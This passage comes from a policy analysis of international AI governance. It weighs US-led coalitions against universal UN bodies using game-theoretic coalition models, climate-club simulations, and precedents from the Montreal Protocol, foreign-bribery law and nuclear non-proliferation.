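In a universal body, governments that censor and spy on their citizens would help write the rules. The World Internet Conference plan, for example, proposes fighting disinformation with a shared global database for tracing AI-generated content across borders, and it offers China's labelling rules as a model. Such a system could expose a fraudster who fakes a politician's voice, but depending on what it recorded, it could also help the police find someone who made a satirical video of their president.

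Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, wants AI governance to be based on international human rights law. That would give critics of censorship a legal standard to appeal to, although governments that already ignore human rights treaties could ignore it too.

Interest in regulating online content extends beyond authoritarian governments. The Group of 77 (2026), a UN bloc of developing countries that issues joint statements with China, called for "information integrity, tolerance and respect" online. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, propose a negotiated declaration on information integrity that would set expectations for online platforms. A broad UN agreement would therefore probably address speech even if China did not join.

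### Agreements on a few dangers

An agreement could avoid the fight over speech by covering only engineered pathogens, loss of control and perhaps a few other catastrophic risks. Rivals would not need to share political values to sign it, since an epidemic would kill people on both sides. Negotiators would also have less to argue about, and inspectors would have less to check.

Including rivals and the rest of the world from the start has some support. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) announced the Geneva launch of a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called for pre-release testing of frontier models, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore a new international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix, citing the Norwegian government, report that 22 leaders backed the appeal at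 its launch.

A short list of dangers does not solve the enforcement problem, however. Some of the abilities most worth limiting, such as sophisticated hacking, are also useful to armies, so governments have a reason to cheat. It may be better to start with biological weapons and loss of control, because a government gains little from a disease or an AI system that it cannot contain.

### Including China or including everyone

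A narrow safety agreement could satisfy people who want China included but disappoint those who want every country included. Governments and other groups sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Group of 77 calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asks for money, technology and training. It supports safe and trustworthy AI in general terms, but its statement does not propose limits on frontier models.

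Developing countries also disagree with each other. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI.

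Some requests from developing countries could make a safety agreement harder to write. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, asks the UN to promote open-source AI and require the transfer of AI technology. But the United States and China might want to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. The two aims conflict only for the few models that could help someone build a weapon.

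An agreement on limits between only the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power counted in the UN panel's figures, but the South Centre rejects decisions made by a "handful of large economies". A global agreement without the United States would have wide support but little control over the most powerful models.

China can benefit from the confusion between the two demands. By supporting developing countries' requests for access and a vote, it can present itself as a champion of multilateral governance without accepting limits or inspections at home. Americans who want to avoid limits can also cite the difficulty of getting 193 countries to agree, although a first agreement on frontier models would need far fewer.

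A two-country agreement could still face problems with the countries it left out. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to their mineral resources in their UN speeches, and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt. These countries cannot build frontier models, but they supply materials the industry uses and could ask for a say in return.

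## When does a coalition grow into a wider regime, and when does it block one?

Supporters of a US-led coalition expect other countries to join once they see its benefits. Economists have studied similar hopes for environmental treaties since the 1990s, and they usually find that countries outside an agreement have little reason to join unless its members offer them something more. Outsiders can free ride, enjoying much of the protection that members provide without contributing to it.

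### Why coalitions stay small

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or comply with one. A lasting treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members stay in it out of their own interest, as the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) reduced the problem to simple algebra. Suppose ten equal countries can each make a safety effort, such as testing their AI models and holding back dangerous ones. Each effort takes 10 from the country that makes it and gives every country, itself included, 3. A country acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each gains 30 and loses 10, for a net gain of 20.

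Four of these countries can form a stable coalition. Each member receives 12 and pays 10, for a gain of 2. If one left, the other three would each pay 10 to receive 9, so they would give up too, and the country that left would end up with nothing. The six outsiders receive 12 without paying. If one joined as the fifth member, it would receive 15 and pay 10, leaving it with 5 instead of 12, so it stays out. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the standard names for these two conditions, internal stability (no member wants to leave) and external stability (no outsider wants to join).

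In Barrett's model, the stable coalition has the smallest whole number of members greater than *c*/*d*, where *c* is the cost of one country's effort and *d* is the benefit each member gets from it. With *c* = 10 and *d* = 3, *c*/*d* is about 3.3, so the stable coalition has four members. Outsiders do much better than members, so each country would rather let others found the coalition.

Barrett argues that the ten countries could not prevent this by agreeing that everyone stops if anyone leaves, because nobody would believe the threat. If one left, the other nine would still gain 17 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would carry on, and the country that left would get 27 instead of 20. A participation threshold, the number of members a treaty needs before it takes effect, has the same weakness. Three countries could credibly refuse to start without a fourth, but nine could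 not credibly hold out for a tenth.

Barrett also found that the most countries cooperate when cooperation matters least. The table applies his formula to the same ten countries, keeping the cost at 10 and changing only the benefit.

| Benefit to each country from one country's effort | Members of the stable coalition | Gain per country if all ten took part | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
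|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 20% |

When the benefit is 6, it is worthwhile for just two countries to act, so the other eight can leave the work to them. When the benefit is 1.2, acting is worthwhile only if nine countries do it, and each of the nine knows that the agreement would fail without it.

Some models give more hopeful results. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a small coalition can become large over time if its members cooperate only partially. The trade-off is that broad agreements are shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones.

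### What would bring an outsider in

Suppose the coalition also offers each member a club good worth *g*, such as access to advanced chips. An outsider that joins spends 10 on safety and gets 3 back as its own share of the benefit, a net loss of 7, so it will join if *g* is at least 7. This loss is the same however many members there are, so a club good worth 7 would bring in all ten countries.

Many club goods change in value as the club grows. If access to each member's market were worth 1, a coalition of four could offer a newcomer only 4, which would be too little for anyone to join. A coalition of seven could offer 7, enough to attract an eighth country, and the offer to the ninth would then be worth 8. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Club Approach* that access to a new technology tends to work the other way, because a country's edge shrinks as more of its competitors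 get the same technology. Access to chips probably has some of both effects. A hospital that uses AI to read scans benefits no matter who else has chips, but the advantage an army gets from them depends on who else has them.

If a rival club offers an exclusive benefit worth *h* and requires no safety effort, a country that joins the coalition gives up *h*, so it joins only if *g* − *h* is at least 7. If American chips are worth 9 to a country and subsidised Chinese data centres are worth 3, the difference is 6 and the country stays out. China can therefore keep a country out of the coalition without matching the American offer. Chinese models that anyone can download lower *g* by making access to American models less valuable, but they are not part of *h* because coalition members can use them too.

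A rival club does less harm if it has the same safety rules. A country would then choose the club with the better benefits and make the safety effort either way, as long as those benefits were worth at least 7. Without such benefits, a second agreement does not help much. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that, with many countries, Barrett's pessimistic result also holds for two agreements. Two agreements are also harder to keep stable than one, because members may want to switch between them.

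### Chips as a weapon and as a reward

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable thing a US-led coalition could offer China, but they give China a reason to join only if joining would change whether it gets them. The United States cannot use chips as a reward for joining if its strategy is to withhold them from China either way. Suppose the chips are worth 9 to China, and joining without them would leave it 7 worse off. If the coalition would supply them as long as China kept its safety rules, joining would leave China 2 better off.

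Both policies leave a country under export controls without chips, so China cannot tell them apart until someone says what would end the controls. Even then, China would have to believe the offer. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes a similar failure. The United States under George W. Bush founded the Asia Pacific Partnership, a club of six countries, including China and India, that was supposed to share low-carbon technology. Parts of the Bush administration opposed any effort to reduce global warming, so other countries doubted that the benefits would arrive. Chinese officials would have similar grounds to doubt an offer of chips while members of Congress are pressing for tighter controls.

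Selling China chips without safety conditions also weakens its incentive to join a coalition that offers them. The US government has already approved large shipments to Chinese companies, and the more chips China has, the less it would gain by joining.

Withholding chips could still be justified, since it may slow China's military use of AI or give American companies time for safety work. The United States could also compromise by offering China older chips and withholding the best ones, though the offer would become less attractive as Huawei's chips improved.

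Market access might be a better reward. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls export restrictions on computing power "structurally transient", because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. The paper proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. This would give Chinese companies a reason to meet the standards without sending chips to the Chinese army, and the reward would grow as more countries joined. Market access would matter little to a government that cared more about military power than exports.

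Making China a founder would avoid the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead together, and the two countries would be the first members of its executive council.

### Where AI does not fit the model

Barrett treats all countries as equal, but only a few can build frontier AI, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much safety a coalition provides. One very large member can change the result by itself. Barrett also assumes that everyone can see who is making the effort. A company might train a dangerous model in secret, and a coalition that could not detect this would be giving chips to a rule-breaker.

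The outsiders in his model are free riders, but in AI they may also be competitors. A country that keeps building while others hold back benefits from the safety their restraint provides and gains a competitive advantage. If that advantage is worth 4, the club good has to be worth 11 instead of 7.

The country whose refusal weakens or blocks an agreement may be the one leading in AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models AI as a race between two countries. The leader refuses a treaty if it is likely to win, values winning highly and thinks a catastrophe improbable. But the paper finds that, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, even a country with an 80% chance of winning could do better by joining. If the leader were still unwilling, the country behind could offer concessions. China might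 therefore have to make the offers that, in a US-led coalition, are supposed to come from the United States.

In the worked example, every country's effort adds the same amount of safety. Preventing loss of control may instead require every country that can build a dangerous system to hold back, which would also make cooperation easier. Suppose there are only two such countries. A country that holds back alone loses 10, but if both hold back, each receives a benefit of 30, for a net gain of 20. Neither can free ride, because neither is safe unless both hold back. Each would hold back if it were confident that the other would, so they need verification more than a reward. But this reasoning, like Tegmark's plan, depends on both governments believing in the danger.

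The simple model also has each country decide only once, although AI changes quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies agreements to hold back frontier AI while the supply of computing power keeps growing. Its simulations treat that growth as given, but the paper notes that a country's investment during a treaty could change how quickly it catches up. It also suggests that repeatedly renewing an agreement could make cooperation easier, since countries that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose by cheating.

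### Climate clubs

Economists and political scientists have tested the idea of a growing club in more detail for climate change, where they have data on costs, trade and emissions. William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%.

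With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in essentially every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. In one example, joining a club of the other rich countries with a $25 carbon price costs the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but leaves it $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

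The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out does not. The same would probably be true for AI. Access to chips or markets might persuade a government to accept model testing and incident reports, but it's much less likely to persuade one to give up a kind of AI that it thinks will decide the next war.

In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, so members are willing to impose them on outsiders. Export controls on chips, by contrast, cost members sales, which is one reason the Dutch government objects to tighter ones. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that there is only one club. China could retaliate, and it has already founded an organization of its own, WAICO.

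Nordhaus also warns about catastrophes in which damage becomes unlimited beyond some level of emissions. Many different groups of countries could keep the world below that level by cutting emissions, so a coalition might survive one country leaving, but not several joining and leaving at once. He did not model this case, which may be the closest to the worst dangers of AI.

Hovi and colleagues asked whether a climate club could start small and grow. They simulated 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, using data on each actor's economy, emissions and vulnerability to climate change. Members had to spend 1% of their national income on cutting emissions. "Enthusiastic" actors founded the club, and "reluctant" ones joined only if they would gain. The reward for joining was better access to members' markets. In some simulations, members also made conditional commitments, promising to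 cut their own emissions further if a particular outsider joined.

The table shows the share of world emissions that the club eventually covered. A club of just the United States and the European Union would raise each member's income by about 0.3% with the small reward, 0.6% with the medium one and 0.75% with the large one.

| Founders | Small reward | Medium reward | Large reward | Medium reward with conditional commitments |
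|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 47% | 100% | 77% |
| European Union | 36% | 61% | 100% | 79% |
| United States and European Union | 50% | 61% | 100% | 79% |
| China | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With neither market access nor conditional commitments, no club attracted new members. The medium reward brought in a few large emitters, and adding conditional commitments raised membership to 11 to 13 actors in the cases shown. Hovi and colleagues consider the large reward very optimistic.

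Conditional commitments are interesting for AI because they don't require the United States to give China any chips. American companies could hold back further on a dangerous kind of training if China's companies did the same. But in the simulations, such promises are completely believable and every member complies. Adding past military disputes between countries weakened these deals in particular, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India. The overall effect was moderate, but Hovi and colleagues chose the weight of those disputes somewhat arbitrarily, and a heavier weight might be appropriate for a contest over AI.

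The poor result for China as a founder is less informative about WAICO than it looks, because the simulations used economic data from 2013. China then produced about 12% of world output, while the United States and the European Union each produced more than 22%. China's market has since grown and would now be a bigger attraction.

The clubs in these simulations also grew only because they admitted anyone who met the requirements. Hovi and colleagues say existing groups such as the G7 and the European Union could not grow this way, because neither would accept a new member merely for its climate policy. A US-led AI coalition that required members to be democracies or American allies would have the same limit, however good its safety rules were.

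### When the largest markets disagree

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argues that international rules depend on whether the great powers agree. He defines great powers as the governments with the largest markets, which in his book *All Politics Is Global* were the United States and the European Union. Internet Governance Project's *drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), a review of the book, sets out the four possible results.

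If the great powers agree and other countries do not strongly object, the whole world adopts effective common rules. If the great powers agree but others object, they avoid universal bodies and set "club" standards through smaller groups. If the great powers disagree and each has allies, they create rival standards, as happened with genetically modified food. If they disagree and other countries' interests vary widely, they produce "sham" standards, which sound universal but which nobody can enforce.

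China's market now makes it a great power by this definition. Drezner's clubs could impose rules on the rest of the world because no great power outside them offered an alternative. A US-led coalition without China is more likely to produce rival standards, even if it includes every rich democracy.

Whether a coalition grows into a wider regime or blocks one could depend on the danger. The United States and China might agree about engineered pathogens but disagree about surveillance, so they could share rules on pathogens and promote rival rules on surveillance. A treaty that tried to cover both might end up as a sham.

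In Cato Unbound's *thickening global government* (2007), Drezner suggested that competing organisations might each improve to attract members. In AI, such competition would help if countries joined the organisations that best prevented accidents. If countries cared more about cheap computing power, the organisations might compete by relaxing their safety rules.

### Many institutions with no single head

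A coalition and a universal body can also coexist. Keohane and Victor use "regime complex" to mean a set of loosely connected institutions that deal with the same problem, with none in charge. Their example is climate change, where the United Nations convention exists alongside the G20, World Bank funds, agreements between pairs of countries and a separate treaty on the ozone layer. They argue that a regime complex arises when powerful countries' interests differ too much for a single institution, and that it can adapt more easily than a single institution can.

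Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applied the idea to AI. They expected different institutions to take on four jobs: sharing scientific knowledge, agreeing on norms and standards, spreading access to AI's benefits, and protecting international security. Some institutions would be open to every state and others only to like-minded ones, an arrangement they call "multi-multilateral". So far they have been right that there would be several institutions. Since they wrote, the United States has launched Pax Silica, China has founded WAICO, and the UN has held its first global dialogue.

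Several institutions can govern the same issue without working well together. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* lists six criteria for judging them: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clear rules, durability and consistency with scientific knowledge. The climate institutions of 2010 did poorly on all six. Coherence, which means that the institutions are compatible and reinforce each other, is probably the hardest to achieve for AI. A coalition could develop model tests that a UN body later adopted, saving the UN years of work. But governments also link issues in one institution to disputes in another. China, for example, could refuse to discuss AI accidents until the United States relaxed its chip controls. Governments can also take a proposal to whichever institution is most likely to accept it, so a country that disliked one body's inspections could move the subject to a weaker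 body.

A single world body would not necessarily be better. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concluded from the history of other regimes that many of the trade-offs of centralisation depend on how well governments design the central institution.

### Conditions for growth and for conflict

A US-led coalition is more likely to grow into a wider regime if:

- it admits any country that keeps its safety rules, China included, and says in advance what evidence it will accept;
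- membership is worth more than the safety effort costs, after subtracting what a country could gain from a rival club or by racing ahead;
- its first rules are cheap enough for reluctant governments to accept, and members promise to do more as others join;
- it can detect cheating and take the benefits back.

It is more likely to block one if:

- it withholds chips from China whatever China does about safety;
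- it and a Chinese-led club compete for members by asking less of them;
- either government makes talks on shared dangers depend on settling the dispute over chips.

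## What happened when leading countries acted first in other fields?

In 1977 the United States became the first country to outlaw bribing foreign officials, and in 1978 it banned most spray cans that used CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Treaties followed nine years later for ozone and twenty years later for bribery. With nuclear weapons, the United States sought a worldwide system first, in 1946. That failed, and it later combined an open treaty with a closed group of suppliers. These cases show whether one country's rules spread, and what governments had to offer or threaten before they did.

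### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and pushed the contents out of spray cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In January 1978 Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, according to EarthSky, and the United States announced its own ban in March.

The American ban dealt with the easiest part of the problem. US shops sold about 2.4 billion spray cans a year, and the CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of them. Most of the others already used different propellants, so the makers of deodorant and hairspray had alternatives. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) lists exemptions for some inhalers, aircraft sprays and insecticides. The US government put off a decision on refrigerators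 and air conditioners.

Few countries copied the ban. The European Community, whose companies still sold large amounts of CFCs for sprays, made only a partial cut. When governments began to discuss a treaty in the early 1980s, each side wanted one based on the rules it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost them almost nothing. The Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which its factories were unlikely to reach.

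In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. The next year American chemical companies began to support international limits. They expected more regulation at home, and national rules would have bound them but not their European competitors. The spray ban probably helped, more by showing American companies that their government was willing to regulate than by setting an example for other countries.

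The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, used in fire extinguishers, in 1992. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so a few small countries could not bring it into force alone.

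### Penalties and payments

Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. *Article 4* of the Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From January 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members were to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members too.

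Duncan Brack, who studied these rules, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about their purpose. Some thought the rules were mainly meant to get more countries to join. Others wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, and saw wider membership as a side effect. The rules served both aims because a non-member that kept the treaty's limits, and supplied data to prove it, could trade like a member. Under UNEP's text of the amended article, a country that has rejected a later set of limits also counts as a non-member for the chemicals those limits cover, so countries could not join once and then ignore every later tightening.

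China and India still had reason to stay out. Their people used few CFCs, but both countries planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households, and the substitutes cost more. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that poorer countries' ability to pay was a major concern in the original talks. At a meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the fund and the extra time developing countries had to meet the targets as inducements to join.

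Members set the fund's first three-year budget at $160 million and explicitly promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund almost certainly helped, since both governments had asked for money and technology. But the ban on exports to non-members was also about to begin, and the dates alone cannot show whether the fund or the ban mattered more.

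Amodei's coalition would similarly combine benefits for members with restrictions on outsiders. However, the ozone restrictions came with stated conditions for lifting them from any country, while American chip controls on China do not.

The threshold would also have to change. The United States alone has more than two-thirds of the computing power in the UN panel's count, so a treaty with a two-thirds threshold could take effect without China. Because China's share is about 15%, only a threshold above 85% would make its membership necessary.

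The larger difficulty is that governments could phase out CFCs and still have refrigerators. Chemical companies expected to sell the replacements, and no army expected CFCs to help it win a war. A fund could pay for a switch to a different coolant, but it probably could not compensate a country for giving up a military technology that a rival may be building.

### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against foreign bribery, came out of the investigations into political corruption that followed Watergate. It put American companies at a disadvantage, because their German and British competitors could still pay bribes and even deduct them from their taxes. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, describes how the US government spent the next twenty years trying to get other countries to adopt the same rule.

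Several senators had expected the law to demonstrate US leadership and make an international agreement easier to reach. At the United Nations, however, a proposed agreement failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over whether all payments to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In world trade talks, other governments first said that corruption was not a trade issue. They later asked for better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and the US negotiators refused. The OECD was more promising because its members were mostly the rich countries whose companies paid the bribes, but they adopted only a general principle in 1976 and did little with it.

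American prosecutors, meanwhile, barely used the law. The two responsible agencies brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. Brewster argues that officials deliberately kept the law's costs to American business low so that Congress would not repeal it, and that the law remained in force as a reason to keep asking for a treaty.

By the 1990s other governments had their own reasons to act. Economists at the World Bank and elsewhere had gathered evidence that bribery damaged poor countries, and the bank's president, James Wolfensohn, began a campaign against it in 1996. Corruption scandals made the subject important to voters in Germany, France and Britain. Transparency International, a campaign group, lobbied for a treaty, as did some large companies, including General Electric, that had decided they would do better if nobody paid bribes.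 In December 1997 the OECD countries and a few others opened a binding convention for signature, which took effect in 1999.

The American campaign was therefore only one cause of the convention, and perhaps not the main one. It had kept a negotiation going that other countries could join once their politics changed.

After that, the United States began to enforce its law seriously. Between 1997 and 2016 the agencies brought 428 cases, and the ten largest fines averaged $484 million. The law covers foreign companies with shares on American stock exchanges, and seven of the ten largest penalties went to foreign companies. Siemens of Germany paid the most, $800 million. Brewster credits the convention because it made other governments accept such prosecutions and help with evidence, so enforcing the law no longer hurt only American firms. A 2002 law against accounting fraud also gave prosecutors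 new tools, so the convention cannot explain the whole increase.

### Did American prosecutions spread?

Signing the OECD convention did not make every government enforce it. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) followed the original signatories from 1998 to 2008 and measured how long each took to bring its first case. A country whose companies had faced an American case was about twenty times more likely to enforce its own law.

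They argued that a foreign prosecution disrupted a country's comfortable habit of not enforcing its own law. It showed companies that they could be punished, helped local prosecutors get support and money, and gave opposition parties an issue to campaign on. Britain and Germany both fitted this pattern, since each began to enforce its law after American authorities opened a case against one of its companies.

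Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test on 29 countries with official data up to 2018. They counted later cases as well as first ones, since the point of the convention is regular enforcement. They also added a measure of how much each country exported to corrupt places. Britain and Germany trade widely, so their companies had more chances to pay bribes, and both American and local prosecutors had more bribes to find. The table converts their estimates into odds.

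| Analysis | How much an American case multiplied the odds of enforcement at home |
|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, first case | About 21 |
| Acorn and Allen, first case, better data | 4.5 |
| Same data in a model that includes later cases: first case | 2.9 |
| Same model: later cases | 1.8, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect |
| With exports to corrupt countries included: first case | 1.6, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect |
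| With exports to corrupt countries included: later cases | 1.2, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect |

The figure of twenty is almost certainly too high, but the later results do not rule out an effect of American pressure. The last model's sample has only 29 countries, so its result for first cases is compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to an increase of about four and a half times. In the 2024 version of the article, Acorn and Allen conclude only that they found no evidence of a sustained increase. American prosecutions may have prompted some governments to bring a case without leading them to enforce the law regularly.

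By the end of 2024, 16 of the convention's 46 parties had yet to punish anyone for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). The OECD cannot force them to do so, but it runs country reviews, and no government can veto the findings or keep them secret.

### The countries outside the convention

China and India are not parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, and their companies may have gained from members' restraint. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, use a formal model to show how the convention could reduce bribery by members' companies while increasing it among non-members' companies. Their data on multinational companies in Vietnam fit this account and suggest that some members' companies began paying bribes through intermediaries. An AI coalition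 could have both problems. Developers outside it might win customers who dislike the coalition's safety rules, and companies inside it might move dangerous work to a partner abroad.

The United States has since stopped leading on anti-bribery enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days, citing American competitiveness, and new guidelines in June narrowed the cases that prosecutors should pursue (Mondaq, *Global Anti-Corruption Insights*, 2026). Other parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had raised concerns in March (OECD Working Group, 2025). *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* (McBride, 2026) found one corporate case dated 2026 on the Justice Department's list, which the department last updated in July.

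Bonucci and Maia Daniel (2026), in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, point out that this competitive argument prevailed everywhere before 1997. Britain, France and Switzerland have continued to bring cases, but Bonucci and Maia Daniel consider it an open question whether the three countries can replace the United States. The treaty gave other countries their own laws, so enforcement did not stop when the United States lost interest. A coalition that depended on American chips and inspectors would find it harder to continue without US support.

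The most encouraging precedent for AI is that a national bribery law created a lobby for an international one. If American developers had to pass strict tests before releasing a model, they would have a strong reason to want the same tests in China. But American business tolerated the bribery law partly because prosecutors hardly enforced it for twenty years. A government worried about Chinese competition would be tempted to leave model tests unenforced too, and the tests would then provide no safety before an international agreement was reached.

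### The bomb: a worldwide offer that failed

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

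The Baruch Plan would have required Moscow to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and American bombs destroyed before controls began, which would have required Washington to disarm before it could check on other countries. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

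Historians disagree about whether the American or Soviet government would have accepted a fairer bargain. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and many Americans did not want to share the secret. The episode is awkward for both sides of the AI argument. Starting with a universal offer was not enough to secure agreement. Nor did a large American lead make the Soviet Union more willing to accept limits, which is at least one case against Anthropic's expectation that China will cooperate more readily when it is far behind.

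### How the IAEA brought in the Soviet Union

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower proposed an international agency, which was established in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency could help countries use nuclear technology and check that they did not use what they received to make bombs, but it had no power to take over mines or abolish weapons.

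Governments wrote the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in a way close to what supporters of a US-led AI coalition have in mind. The United States began drafting with a small group of Western and allied countries and said it was ready to go ahead without the Soviet Union. In 1956 it widened the group to twelve, adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, before taking the text to a conference of 81 countries. The newcomers could change the text, and India in particular resisted inspections that it thought would keep poorer countries dependent.

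The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency shows that a coalition's draft can become a worldwide agreement. It helped that the Soviet Union joined the negotiations before the text was final, and that the statute did not limit either superpower's own weapons.

### A treaty drafted by rivals

In the 1960s, as France and China also began testing nuclear bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from doing the same. Together they wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and they presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it.

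For several years, Washington had promoted a nuclear-armed fleet that its NATO allies would help to control. Moscow refused any treaty that might give West Germany a share in such weapons. The United States eventually dropped the fleet, and the treaty talks could then move forward. It kept the alliance and the American weapons in Europe that remained under its control. The two governments could negotiate while belonging to hostile alliances, but the shared fleet was incompatible with the agreement.

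Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. About 190 countries are now members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and China, which for years condemned the treaty as discriminatory, joined only in 1992.

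A similar AI treaty between Washington and Beijing might be possible if both wanted to keep a dangerous ability from everyone else. They would probably find it much easier to agree on limits for third countries than for themselves. The Congo, South Africa and India would find such an arrangement familiar.

### The suppliers' club

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Advisers at the US State Department warned that new nuclear countries, or "even subnational groups", could threaten the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, helped organise a group of countries that sold nuclear technology. Seven of them met in London in 1975, and the group became the Nuclear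 Suppliers Group.

The seven included the Soviet Union and also France, which had not joined the NPT. French diplomats warned of "political dangers" in restricting exports to unstable countries, the National Security Archive reports, but France joined the group after Kissinger reassured them. France's participation made the group possible but weakened it, because the suppliers could adopt only what France would accept. The suppliers published their first guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 member governments, and its rules are voluntary, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

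On a favourable reading, the closed group repaired a weakness in the open treaty. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes the London meeting as an effort to strengthen a young regime, and the group's own *Why was the NSG created?* presents it as a way for suppliers to interpret the treaty's export rules consistently. The treaty had said little about how to treat customers that had not joined it. A country outside the treaty could buy a reactor and accept inspections of that reactor alone, while a member without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material. A country could therefore avoid the wider inspections by refusing to join.

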